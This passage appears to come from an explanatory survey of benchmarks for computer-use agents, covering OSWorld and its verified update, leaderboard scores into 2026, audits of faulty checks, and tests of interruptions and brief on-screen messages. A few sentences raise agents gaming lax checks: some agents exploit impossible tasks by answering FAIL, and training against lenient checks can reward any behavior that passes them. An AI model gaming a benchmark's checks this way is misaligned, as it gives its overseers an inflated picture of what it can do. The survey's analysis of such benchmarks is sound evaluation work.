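| GPT-4V | – | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4o | 11.36 | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
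| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | 4.81 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |

The best agent, GPT-4, worked from the accessibility tree alone, without screenshots. GPT-4o did about as well with the tree as with both the tree and a screenshot. The tree probably helped so much because it gives the position of each element, which the models could not judge well from a picture. Among 550 failed attempts that the researchers examined, more than 75% included inaccurate clicks. Agents often clicked the wrong place repeatedly until they ran out of steps, or opened something by accident and could not get back.

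All these scores are very low, and the impossible tasks make them look better than they are. An agent that immediately answered FAIL every time would have scored 8.1%, more than any model achieved from screenshots alone. Few agents exploited this (GPT-4V with marks recognized five of the 30 impossible tasks), but Xie and colleagues noticed that some gave up too easily, including Gemini-Pro with screenshots. The paper reports that GPT-4V with marks scored 13.34% on the possible tasks, but its overall score of 11.77% implies about 11.3%, so the published figure is probably a typo.

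Tasks that span several programs were especially hard for the models. The best model score was 7.56%, from GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, while people scored 73.27%. People scored between 70% and 75% in every group of programs, whereas GPT-4 scored 26.53% on VS Code and GIMP but 3.58% on office documents.

Xie and colleagues also tested agents on a messier desktop. They took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V with marks did relatively well, with a success rate of 50.79%. Then they moved the window, shrank it to its smallest size, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. Success fell by 60% to 80%, which would leave it between about 10% and 20%. Agents sometimes switched to the right window but didn't maximize it. Part of the drop may be chance, since an agent tends to do worse when it repeats tasks that were picked because it had done well on them. Even so, a drop this large suggests that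 GPT-4V depended heavily on a tidy starting screen.

Other experiments in the paper are too small to show much. In one, giving the model more of its earlier screenshots did not help, but the test used only a tenth of the tasks, which at a 5% success rate is about two successes. In another, results on Ubuntu and Windows had a correlation of 0.7, and the paper concludes that findings carry over from one to the other. The success rates were 4.88% and 2.55%, so if all 43 Windows tasks were used, the correlation is based on roughly three successes.

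### Where the human figure comes from

People completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%), with a median time of 112 seconds. The participants were computer science students with basic computer skills who had never seen the tasks or used the software. Under the same conditions, people completed 88% of 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites, with a median time of 35 seconds.

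The figure therefore measures how well capable beginners do. Someone who edits images in GIMP every week would presumably do better on the GIMP tasks. Xie and colleagues did not analyze why people failed, so it is hard to know how many failures came from unfamiliar software, how many from carelessness and how many from faulty tasks.

People scored 84.91% on tasks that took less than a minute and 49.57% on those that took more than three minutes. The researchers sorted tasks by the time people needed, and someone who is stuck takes longer, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that people are bad at long tasks.

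### OSWorld-Verified

Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before the first release. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 further problems. A team of about ten people spent two months fixing them, and XLANG Lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. It replaced the original and is what most people now mean by "OSWorld".

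Many of the problems arose because websites had been redesigned, had begun blocking bots, or no longer offered the dates that a booking task required. The team updated the checks, extended the booking periods and replaced some sites with similar ones.

In other tasks, the checks rejected correct work. One task asks the agent to join two CSV files (plain-text tables) without saying what to do with the second header row, and the revised check accepts any reasonable choice. Another asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the original check failed agents over how they treated the blank line between them. The original benchmark also listed a change to VS Code's background as impossible, but an agent could make it by installing an extension.

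XLANG Lab also found that scores depended on the speed of the computer running the test, which it called "seemingly absurd". In one task, the agent has to paste a picture at the cursor. The setup script places the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which works only if Writer has finished loading. On a slow computer, the cursor could end up elsewhere. The revised scripts wait for files to open. The tests can also now run on up to 50 cloud machines at once, which cuts the time from more than ten hours to less than one.

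XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the checks and altered instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, says the update affected most instructions. Either way, scores from before July 2025 come from a somewhat different test, and so does the human estimate of about 72%, which XLANG Lab kept instead of testing people again. If the fixes made correct answers more likely to count, people would probably score higher now.

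The lab also introduced verified results, for which the OSWorld team runs the agent itself or a trusted institution supplies its records of the test. Until then, developers had run their own copies of the benchmark, and some had modified the tasks to get higher scores.

### From 12% to 90%

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the team's official table of verified results as of August 7, 2026. This selection starts with the best score from the 2024 paper. "Code" means that the agent could run its own programs or commands as a separate kind of action, besides using the mouse and keyboard.

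| Date | Agent | Score (%) | Step limit | Extra help |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2 | 15 | Accessibility tree |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8 | 150 | Code |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9 | 100 | Code, ten attempts |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6 | 100 | Code, ten attempts |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 100 | Code |
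| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4 | 100 | None |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6 | 100 | Code |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2 | 100 | Code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | 100 | None |

The date when agents overtook people depends on whether multiple attempts and code actions are allowed. Agent S3 passed the human score in December 2025 by less than one task's worth of points, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose one of them. With Claude Opus 4.5 and a single attempt per task, it averaged 66.0%. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent passed the human score in February with one attempt per task. In April, two models passed it without code actions: H Company's Holo3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which scored 73.1%.

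Much of the rise in scores since 2024 reflects better models, but agents also get far more steps than the original limit of 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. More steps don't always help, as the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100.

For some models, the agent framework matters at least as much. A framework organizes one or more models into a fixed procedure, in which one model often plans while another finds the place to click. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own with 100 steps, but 56.0% as part of the framework Agent S2.5.

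The 90.2% also belongs to a framework, made by the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026), a local news report, breaks down the score. The agent completed all 24 tasks on Ubuntu itself and 24 of the 26 on image editing. It earned 78.81 points, or about 85%, on 93 tasks that span several programs. OSWorld originally had 101 such tasks, so the company evidently left out the eight that use Google Drive. The founder credits the harness more than the underlying model, but the leaderboard doesn't name the model, so we can't separate the two contributions.

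Claude Fable 5's 86.0% is the highest verified score for a model working without code actions or an accessibility tree. It is better evidence of skill with a GUI than the framework's score, which differs from it by about 15 tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and the leaderboard lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for such results only because nobody repeated the test. Among agents with several runs, the standard deviation is between 0.2 and 2.2 points, so differences of two or three points near the top may well be due to chance.

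At these levels few tasks remain for better agents to solve, and some of those may be faulty. In June, *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the team's newer benchmark, which uses much longer tasks.

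## What an OSWorld score does and does not show

By August 2026, the best agents failed the equivalent of only 35 to 50 of the 361 tasks that most OSWorld tests use. According to a review by Epoch AI, a similar number of tasks may have serious errors, and agents can complete many of the others with little clicking. Epoch AI did the review when the best score was almost 70%, and the OSWorld team keeps revising the tasks, so some of its details may be out of date.

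### Epoch AI's task-by-task review

One of the review's two authors checked every task to see whether an agent could complete it from a terminal alone, whether scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether it had serious errors. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are rough estimates. Some of the categories also overlap.

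| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---:|
| An agent needs only a terminal | About 15% |
| Scripts can replace much of the clicking | Another 30% |
| The task has serious errors | About 10% |
| The task relies on live websites | About 10% |
| The instruction changed after the July 2025 update | About 10% |

Some of the terminal tasks are explicitly about typed commands, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. Others, like installing a VS Code extension from a file, can also be done through menus. A typical task suited to scripts is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but it can then do the rest with a few lines of Python.

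Agents that the official leaderboard lists without code actions can still write scripts. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages for handling tables, although its harness had no code tool. Claude Fable 5, also listed without code actions, may therefore have typed some commands while earning its 86.0% score. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

Epoch AI defends the terminal tasks as a legitimate part of computer use. This seems right, since someone who wants blank cells filled rarely cares how it's done. Checking the final state also allows any valid route, unlike the offline benchmarks. But allowing any route makes a rise in scores harder to interpret, because an agent can improve on OSWorld by getting better at Python without getting better at using a GUI.

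OSWorld's checks can be too strict or too lenient. In one task, the agent must show rental cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The check also requires a pickup and return time of 12 p.m., which is not in the instruction. In another, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet starts at 260%, and the check accepts any lower zoom level, so an agent that shrank it to an unreadable 10% would pass. Some answer keys are also wrong. For one task about a median price, the expected answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

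With an error rate of 10%, the last few points of a score may depend on how an agent happens to handle faulty tasks. Scores can still exceed 90%, because some errors are lax checks that make tasks easier to pass.

Some tasks rely on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend. The check depends on elements being at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so no agent can pass if TripAdvisor reorganizes the page.

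Many other instructions are ambiguous without being wrong. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes are also grouped. One Epoch AI author thought this made the task impossible to interpret, while the other guessed the intended answer. Epoch AI argues that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people completed 72% in the original study. That limit isn't firm, because people can guess correctly on an ambiguous task and fail a clear one.

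### Correct work scored as failure

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated how often benchmarks fail agents unfairly. They took 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 of them from OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently reviewed the actions and screenshots from each attempt. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed, and a majority vote settled the remaining disputes.

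| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3 |

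Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task and the evaluator rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery data. On AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked.

These rates are imprecise. Given the margin of error, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%, and the rate for OSWorld alone from about 10% to 29%. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. On the 104 attempts they all judged, Claude Sonnet considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong.

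Faulty checks matter more as agents improve, because they cause a growing share of the recorded failures. Suppose the checks reject every correct answer on 5% of tasks and make no other mistakes. An agent that completes 60% of those tasks and 60% of the rest scores 57%, and about 7% of its recorded failures are tasks it completed. If the agent completes 95% of each group instead, it scores about 90%, and nearly half of its recorded failures are tasks it completed.

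A second audit also found many attempts wrongly marked as failures. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed failed OSWorld-Verified attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found 37 that deserved to pass and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. On the official leaderboard, the same model failed the equivalent of 134 tasks when allowed 100 steps. If the audited run had a similar number of failures, roughly a quarter of them were scored wrongly.

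Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't estimate how often agents pass without doing the task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* did check every attempt that the scripts had passed, and found none that should have failed. This is consistent with Epoch AI's example of a lax check, because an agent that zooms out sensibly deserves to pass, even if the check would also pass a careless one. The finding is less reassuring for agents trained against similar checks, since training can reward any behavior that passes them.

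### Why agents really fail

For the 122 failures that were genuine, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail:

- Checking and feedback: 39.3%. In most of these cases, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect.
- Planning: 35.2%. The agent ignored part of the instruction, kept returning to a plan that couldn't work, or relied on a feature that didn't exist.
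- Execution: 13.9%. The agent clicked the wrong place, used a tool incorrectly or lost information from an earlier step.
- Other or unclear: 11.5%.

In one WorkArena attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing that there were no results. The screenshots contained everything the agent needed to notice this, so video wouldn't have helped. A simple program could flag many such cases by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, though it would also flag pages that were slow to load.

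In OSWorld's first experiments, more than 75% of failures included inaccurate clicks. The smaller share of execution errors here fits the improvement in grounding since 2024, but Xie and colleagues counted any failure that included a bad click, while Dong and colleagues chose one cause for each failure.

The order of the top two causes, planning failures and feedback failures, is also uncertain. An agent that repeats itself may have no other idea, which counts as a planning failure, or may not have noticed that its action had no effect, which counts as a feedback failure. The two are hard to tell apart from a recording, and the two model reviewers agreed only moderately on causes. The gap between these two causes and execution errors is large enough to take more seriously.

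### OSWorld-Pro: grading the steps along the way

A final-state check gives the same score to an agent that failed immediately and one that nearly finished. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. Most subgoals depend on earlier ones. One task is to produce a quarterly business report. Its 13 subgoals include creating a spreadsheet, adding a chart and putting that chart into a presentation.

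The tasks use an average of 3.45 programs each, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Of the 305 tasks, 117 involve less common programs, 109 require at least four programs, and 79 run on other versions of Linux or with other desktop interfaces.

The benchmark also includes 67,264 human labels, which took more than 5,000 hours to produce. For each step in recorded attempts, annotators marked the intended subgoal, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues used these labels to choose a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then graded the agents in the main results.

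Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro. OSWorld tasks are mostly short, and the score is the average of the marks that scripts gave to each task's final state. OSWorld-Pro tasks are longer, and the score is the share of them in which GPT-5.6 Sol, after reading the whole attempt, judged every feasible subgoal complete. Because the tasks, the judge and the scoring rule all differ, the 7.7-point gap doesn't show how often Opus 5 reaches the right result by a bad route. Longer tasks alone would probably lower the score.

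The main score doesn't give partial credit either, since missing one feasible subgoal fails the whole task. The separate figures for subgoals contain more of the information that the benchmark was built to provide:

| Model | Whole tasks completed (%) | Feasible subgoals completed (%) | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 9.9 |
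| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 85.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 93.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4 | 93.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1 | 78.2 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 52.5 | 21.2 |

OSWorld-Pro doesn't establish a new ranking among the strongest models. It has 305 tasks, so each score near 75% has a margin of error of about five points, and the top five models in this table are effectively tied. Counting subgoals instead of whole tasks puts the GPT-5.6 models ahead of the Claude models. Steel.dev also lists an OSWorld score of 83.4% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic measured it with its own revised harness.

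The gap between strong and weak models is much wider on OSWorld-Pro than on OSWorld. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on the official OSWorld leaderboard, as Yutori reproduces it, 8 points below Opus 5. On OSWorld-Pro, it is 47 points behind. It completed 40.2% of the tasks with less common programs, compared with 81.2% for Opus 5, and 10.1% of those on unfamiliar versions of Linux or desktop interfaces, compared with 74.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models mostly train on Ubuntu with its standard desktop, which OSWorld also uses. If so, a high OSWorld score may partly reflect familiarity with that setup.

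Part of the drop may simply come from a mismatch between the model and the harness, for instance in how they scale coordinates. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks advanced the subgoal it was working on, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5, and in one example it couldn't hit the button that closes a window. Such trouble with basic clicks is odd for a model that scored 75.2% on OSWorld.

The judge agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, almost as often as a second person did (95.6%). But the main score depends on about nine such verdicts per task on average, and one mistake can change the result. If errors were independent, the judge would get all nine right only about 58% of the time. The true figure should be higher because errors tend to cluster, but it is probably still below 94.1%.

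OSWorld-Pro also shows wasted effort that a final-state check misses. In one attempt, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the task. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on it, compared with 39.8 for Sonnet 5 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3. Costs vary even among models with similar scores, from $0.51 per task for GPT-5.6 Luna to $9.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

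### OSWorld-Human: extra steps and waiting time

An agent gets the same OSWorld credit for completing a task whether it takes one minute or an hour. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task they estimate would take a person with basic skills less than 30 seconds.

One study timed two agent frameworks on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, spent 53% of its time planning and 34% reviewing its previous actions. GTA1, running on o3, spent 97% of its time generating several possible plans at each step and having a model choose between them. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took about 3% of the time or less in both. Steps became up to about three times slower as a task went on, because each request to the model included a longer history.

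Abhyankar and colleagues had two computer science students work out the fewest actions a person would need for each of the 369 tasks. The average ranges from 2.8 actions in GIMP to 13.2 in LibreOffice Calc. The students also grouped actions that a person could choose from the same screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Calc tasks average 4.5 of these groups, so an agent that planned several actions at once could save a lot of time.

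The researchers combined success and efficiency in one number, the weighted efficiency score:

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar f}{S}\right)$$

For each of the *n* tasks, *r*ᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, *h*ᵢ is the number of steps a person needs, and *a*ᵢ is the number the agent took. An agent that succeeds in ten steps where a person needs five gets half credit. The second factor penalizes long failures, using the average number of steps in failed attempts, *f̄*, and the step limit, *S*.

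The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, had a success rate of 41.4% but a WES of 15.6%, or 9.6% with grouped actions. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But those figures are 41.4% divided by each WES, which also includes a penalty for failed tasks. An agent that wasted no steps on the tasks it completed but used half the step limit on those it failed would still have a ratio of 2.

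Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 ranks first and UI-TARS-1.5 second with or without efficiency scoring, but some agents below them change places. UI-TARS-72B-DPO rises from sixth to third, and GPT-4o with a screenshot and accessibility tree rises from tenth to fourth, although it completed only 10.9% of tasks. The comparison isn't quite even because each agent's penalty depends on its own step limit, and these limits range from 15 to 100.

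These timings come from 2025 agents and may not apply to current ones. *cua-speedrun* (2026) introduced a newer standardized speed test, with results on OSWorld and its successor.

### Computer Agent Arena: users choose the better agent

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a group that shares members with OSWorld's, describes a platform where users supply the tasks and judge the results. A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop and writes an instruction, which two anonymous agents attempt on identical machines. The user watches both, chooses the better one or declares a tie, and says whether each completed the task correctly.

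The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing unsuitable tasks and very weak agents. The 1,058 users included 821 paid participants. A statistical model turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If two agents have ratings *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ, the estimated probability that a user prefers the first, leaving ties aside, is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_b-E_a)/400}}$$

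| Agent | Elo rating | Judged correct (%) | Votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0 | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3 | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9 | 533 |
| OpenAI Operator | 1064 | 37.4 | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3 | 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8 | 377 |

This test does change the ranking. CoAct-1 led OSWorld-Verified in August 2025, about 17 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, but came fifth in the arena. By the formula, users would prefer Sonnet 4 to CoAct-1 about 67% of the time. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its rating has a margin of error of roughly 65 points. Its fifth place is therefore uncertain, but CoAct-1 probably wasn't the best agent for these users. The other changes among the leading agents are smaller.

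CoAct-1 can write code and call software tools as well as click, so it is suited to the many OSWorld tasks that scripts can solve. In the arena, it did well on technical work such as debugging but often chose the wrong tool for everyday tasks. Some of its errors happened outside the GUI, so users watching the recording couldn't see what had gone wrong. These results support Epoch AI's concern that skill with scripts can raise an OSWorld score without making an agent better at general computer use.

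The choice of tasks affected the ranking even within the arena. When Wang and colleagues split 1,000 tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the rest. The arena's instructions were also more ambiguous than OSWorld's, and agents could ask the user questions. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

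Correctness influenced users' choices most. When both agents completed a task, users showed no consistent preference for the one that was faster or took fewer steps. That seems to conflict with OSWorld-Human's emphasis on waiting time, but most participants were paid to watch, and people waiting for an agent to finish their own work may be less patient.

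## D-GARA and DynamicGUIBench: interruptions and messages that disappear

Most OSWorld and AndroidWorld tasks run without interruption. On people's own devices, batteries run low, apps crash and messages pop up during other work. A permission dialog that stays open until someone answers it will be in the agent's next screenshot, so the agent has to deal with it before returning to its task. An error message that fades after two seconds may never appear in a screenshot. D-GARA and an earlier benchmark, GUI-Robust, test agents on disturbances that stay on the screen, while DynamicGUIBench, from April 2026, includes information that disappears.

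### The chance of catching a brief message

Suppose the harness takes a screenshot every *T* seconds, and a message appears at a random moment and stays for *d* seconds. The wait until the next screenshot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T* seconds. The screenshot shows the message if that wait is no longer than *d*, so the probability is:

$$P(\text{seen}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

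An agent that takes a screenshot every four seconds has a 50% chance of capturing a message that stays on screen for two seconds. If a task depends on three such messages appearing at unrelated times, the agent has a one-in-eight chance of capturing all three.

Many agents are slower than that. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), which studies attacks that exploit the delay between a screenshot and the action based on it, measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. Typical harnesses take another two to three seconds to return the next screenshot, according to *cua-speedrun*. Screenshots are then about nine seconds apart, which gives the agent a 22% chance of seeing a message that stays up for two seconds.

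The formula holds only if the timing of the message is unrelated to that of the screenshots, but many brief messages are responses to the agent's own click. If a message appears immediately and lasts two seconds, a screenshot taken one second after the click always captures it, and one taken after three seconds never does. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found that OSWorld's official agent scripts pause for anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. After a short pause, however, the screenshot may show a page that is still loading.

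Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen continuously. It can interrupt the main agent's reasoning, cancel an outdated action, or end a pause as soon as the screen is ready. On 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks, the agent succeeded 68.0% of the time with NightWatch and 66.3% without it. A difference that small could be due to chance, which suggests that few OSWorld tasks depend on what happens between screenshots.

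### D-GARA: interruptions during a live run

Chen and colleagues built D-GARA around 152 tasks in eight commercial Android apps, including the shopping app JD.com, the social network Weibo and the map app Amap. (Their comparison table lists seven apps, but their per-app task counts cover eight and add up to 152.) Network problems make up 43% of the interruptions, and low-battery or overheating warnings make up 28%. The rest are update prompts, feedback forms, permission requests, crashes and freezes.

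Before each action, the harness captures a screenshot and the XML layout, a text description of the elements on the screen. It compares the layout with a set of rules. One rule for Amap fires when the layout contains at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". The harness then opens a dialog asking for permission to use the phone's location, takes a new screenshot and gives that to the agent, so the agent always sees the interruption.

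The main advantage over inserting a picture of a pop-up into a recording is that the agent's answer changes what happens next. If the agent accepts the location request, it lands in the phone's settings and has to find its way back; if it refuses, the app closes.

After every action, the harness checks whether the layout shows that the goal has been reached, for example by a "Liked" label on a video's button. People then review the automatic verdicts. As in AndroidWorld, the agent can reach the goal through any sequence of actions, but it fails if it declares the task complete too early.

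Besides the ordinary success rate, Chen and colleagues report a robust success rate (RSR), which covers only the tasks an agent can solve undisturbed:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{tasks solved both with and without the interruption}}{\text{tasks solved without the interruption}}$$

| Model | Success, undisturbed (%) | Success, interrupted (%) | RSR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 | 68.4 | 73.8 |
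| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 60.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7 | 39.5 | 48.1 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9 | 27.0 | 39.6 |

Success fell by 17.5 points on average, with the smallest drop for GPT-4o and the largest for AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained to operate phones.

The RSR overstates the harm from interruptions. GPT-4o solved 105 tasks without interruptions and 92 with them, but it solved only 70 in both conditions. That leaves 22 tasks it solved only when interrupted. A low-battery warning doesn't make a task easier, so these 22 must mostly reflect ordinary variation between runs, as must some of the 35 tasks it solved only without interruptions. With this much variation, an agent's RSR would be well below 100% even if nothing interrupted it. The drop in success rate is a better measure, although GPT-4o's net loss of 13 tasks is small enough that it could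 be due to chance.

The agents also had help with clicking. In the main experiment, they chose actions from the screenshot but took the coordinates from the XML layout. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the coordinates itself, it scored only 45.3% without interruptions and 41.3% with them.

### Closing the pop-up is the easy part

Many of D-GARA's dialogs can be dismissed, for example with a "Close" button next to "Install Now", and agents usually dismissed them. Chen and colleagues therefore tested dialogs with only the harder option, so that the agent had to install the update and then return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's RSR fell from 96.2% on dialogs with two buttons to 41.3% on those with one, and AgentCPM-GUI's fell from 82.4% to 9.3%.

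In one example, GPT-4o had just typed a search term when the app crashed. It recognized the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the term. The screenshot showed that the box now held a suggested search, but GPT-4o's action history still listed the typing as done, and the model apparently relied on the history over the screenshot.

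Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AndroidReality* when they added disturbances to AndroidWorld. Some agents dismissed a pop-up but then failed a task they had completed without it, either by resuming the wrong part or by stopping early. Others treated the pop-up as part of the task and used most of their steps on it. The eight open models in the study lost 13 to 36 points overall, but pop-ups caused only part of the drop. Display changes, such as larger text or a rotated screen, hurt performance more consistently.

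D-GARA's models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have trouble. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, tested 16 models on 236 tasks in an extended version of AndroidWorld, with up to three attempts per task. Unexpected windows, system alerts and jumps to other apps had these effects:

| | Undisturbed (%) | Interrupted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
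| People | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 55.1 |

Training seems to help agents handle these interruptions. Gan and colleagues raised GUI-Owl-7B's score with interruptions from 43.2% to 45.3% by training it on undisturbed tasks, and to 54.2% by training it on tasks with the same type of interruption. When the harness forced the agent into a repeating cycle of screens, training with such cycles barely changed its score (35.6% to 36.4%). An agent can apparently learn to handle a pop-up more easily than it can learn to notice that it is repeating the same screens.

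### GUI-Robust: the same problem on recorded screens

Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) had already tested interruptions offline in *GUI-Robust*. They collected 5,318 tasks by recording volunteers using 392 websites and Windows programs. Only 200 of these tasks, less than 4%, contain one of seven types of abnormality: an action that has no effect, a login page, a CAPTCHA, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a slow page or a lost network connection. These came up naturally during the recordings, so they are probably more typical of web use than invented ones.

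A task counts as a success only if every action and position matches the recording. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the five models tested, completed 21.6% of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of abnormal ones. The two sets use different underlying tasks, so the interruptions may not account for the whole gap.

The answer key also requires some unusual behavior. When an advertisement covers the page, the agent has to report it to a human and then close it. An agent that just closes the advertisement, as most people would, fails because its actions don't match the recorded sequence. Asking for help makes more sense on a login page or a CAPTCHA, and few other benchmarks give credit for it. On one unexpected login page, UI-TARS chose to click a link that would only have led back to the same page.

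General models were better at choosing the type of action but could rarely locate the target. On abnormal tasks, GPT-4o chose the right type of action 55.1% of the time and the right position 2.0% of the time. Since one wrong position fails the task, its success rate was zero, which reflects its grounding more than how it handles interruptions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a single recorded route and propose a live version as future work.

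### DynamicGUIBench: what happened between two screenshots

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* that both earlier benchmarks leave the disturbance visible. Their benchmark, DynamicGUIBench, has 149 desktop tasks built on OSWorld's software. Scripts trigger events during each task, and the benchmark includes stored copies of web pages so that the sites don't change between tests.

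In one task, an agent tries to log in to a website. A cache error message with an instruction to click "Refresh" appears and disappears between two screenshots. An ordinary agent misses it, sees the login page again and keeps clicking "Login". If the message appears after the same delay each time, a harness that waits a fixed time before each screenshot can keep missing it, however often the agent clicks.

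The benchmark has four categories. Their sizes below follow from the published percentages.

| Category | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---:|
| Interruptive UI states | A security prompt or configuration error blocks the work | 16 |
| Ephemeral reference | The task depends on the setting the user last chose | 85 |
| Dynamic list selection | The agent must pick the most recent email as the inbox changes | 22 |
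| Content-triggered interaction | A cue in a video's subtitles determines what to do | 26 |

More than half the tasks are ephemeral references, which depend on recent selections, earlier steps or last-used settings. These tasks involve partial observability because the current screenshot may not show that information, but an agent with a good memory could solve them without extra frames. A changing list still shows its current contents. The two remaining categories, interruptions and content cues, most directly test whether an agent misses something brief, but they have only 42 tasks between them.

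Scores are low throughout. The table compares them with scores on OSWorld, which Liu, Pan and colleagues also report, with a limit of 50 steps on both:

| Agent | DynamicGUIBench (%) | OSWorld (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8.1 | 27.2 |
| o3 | 8.7 | 17.2 |
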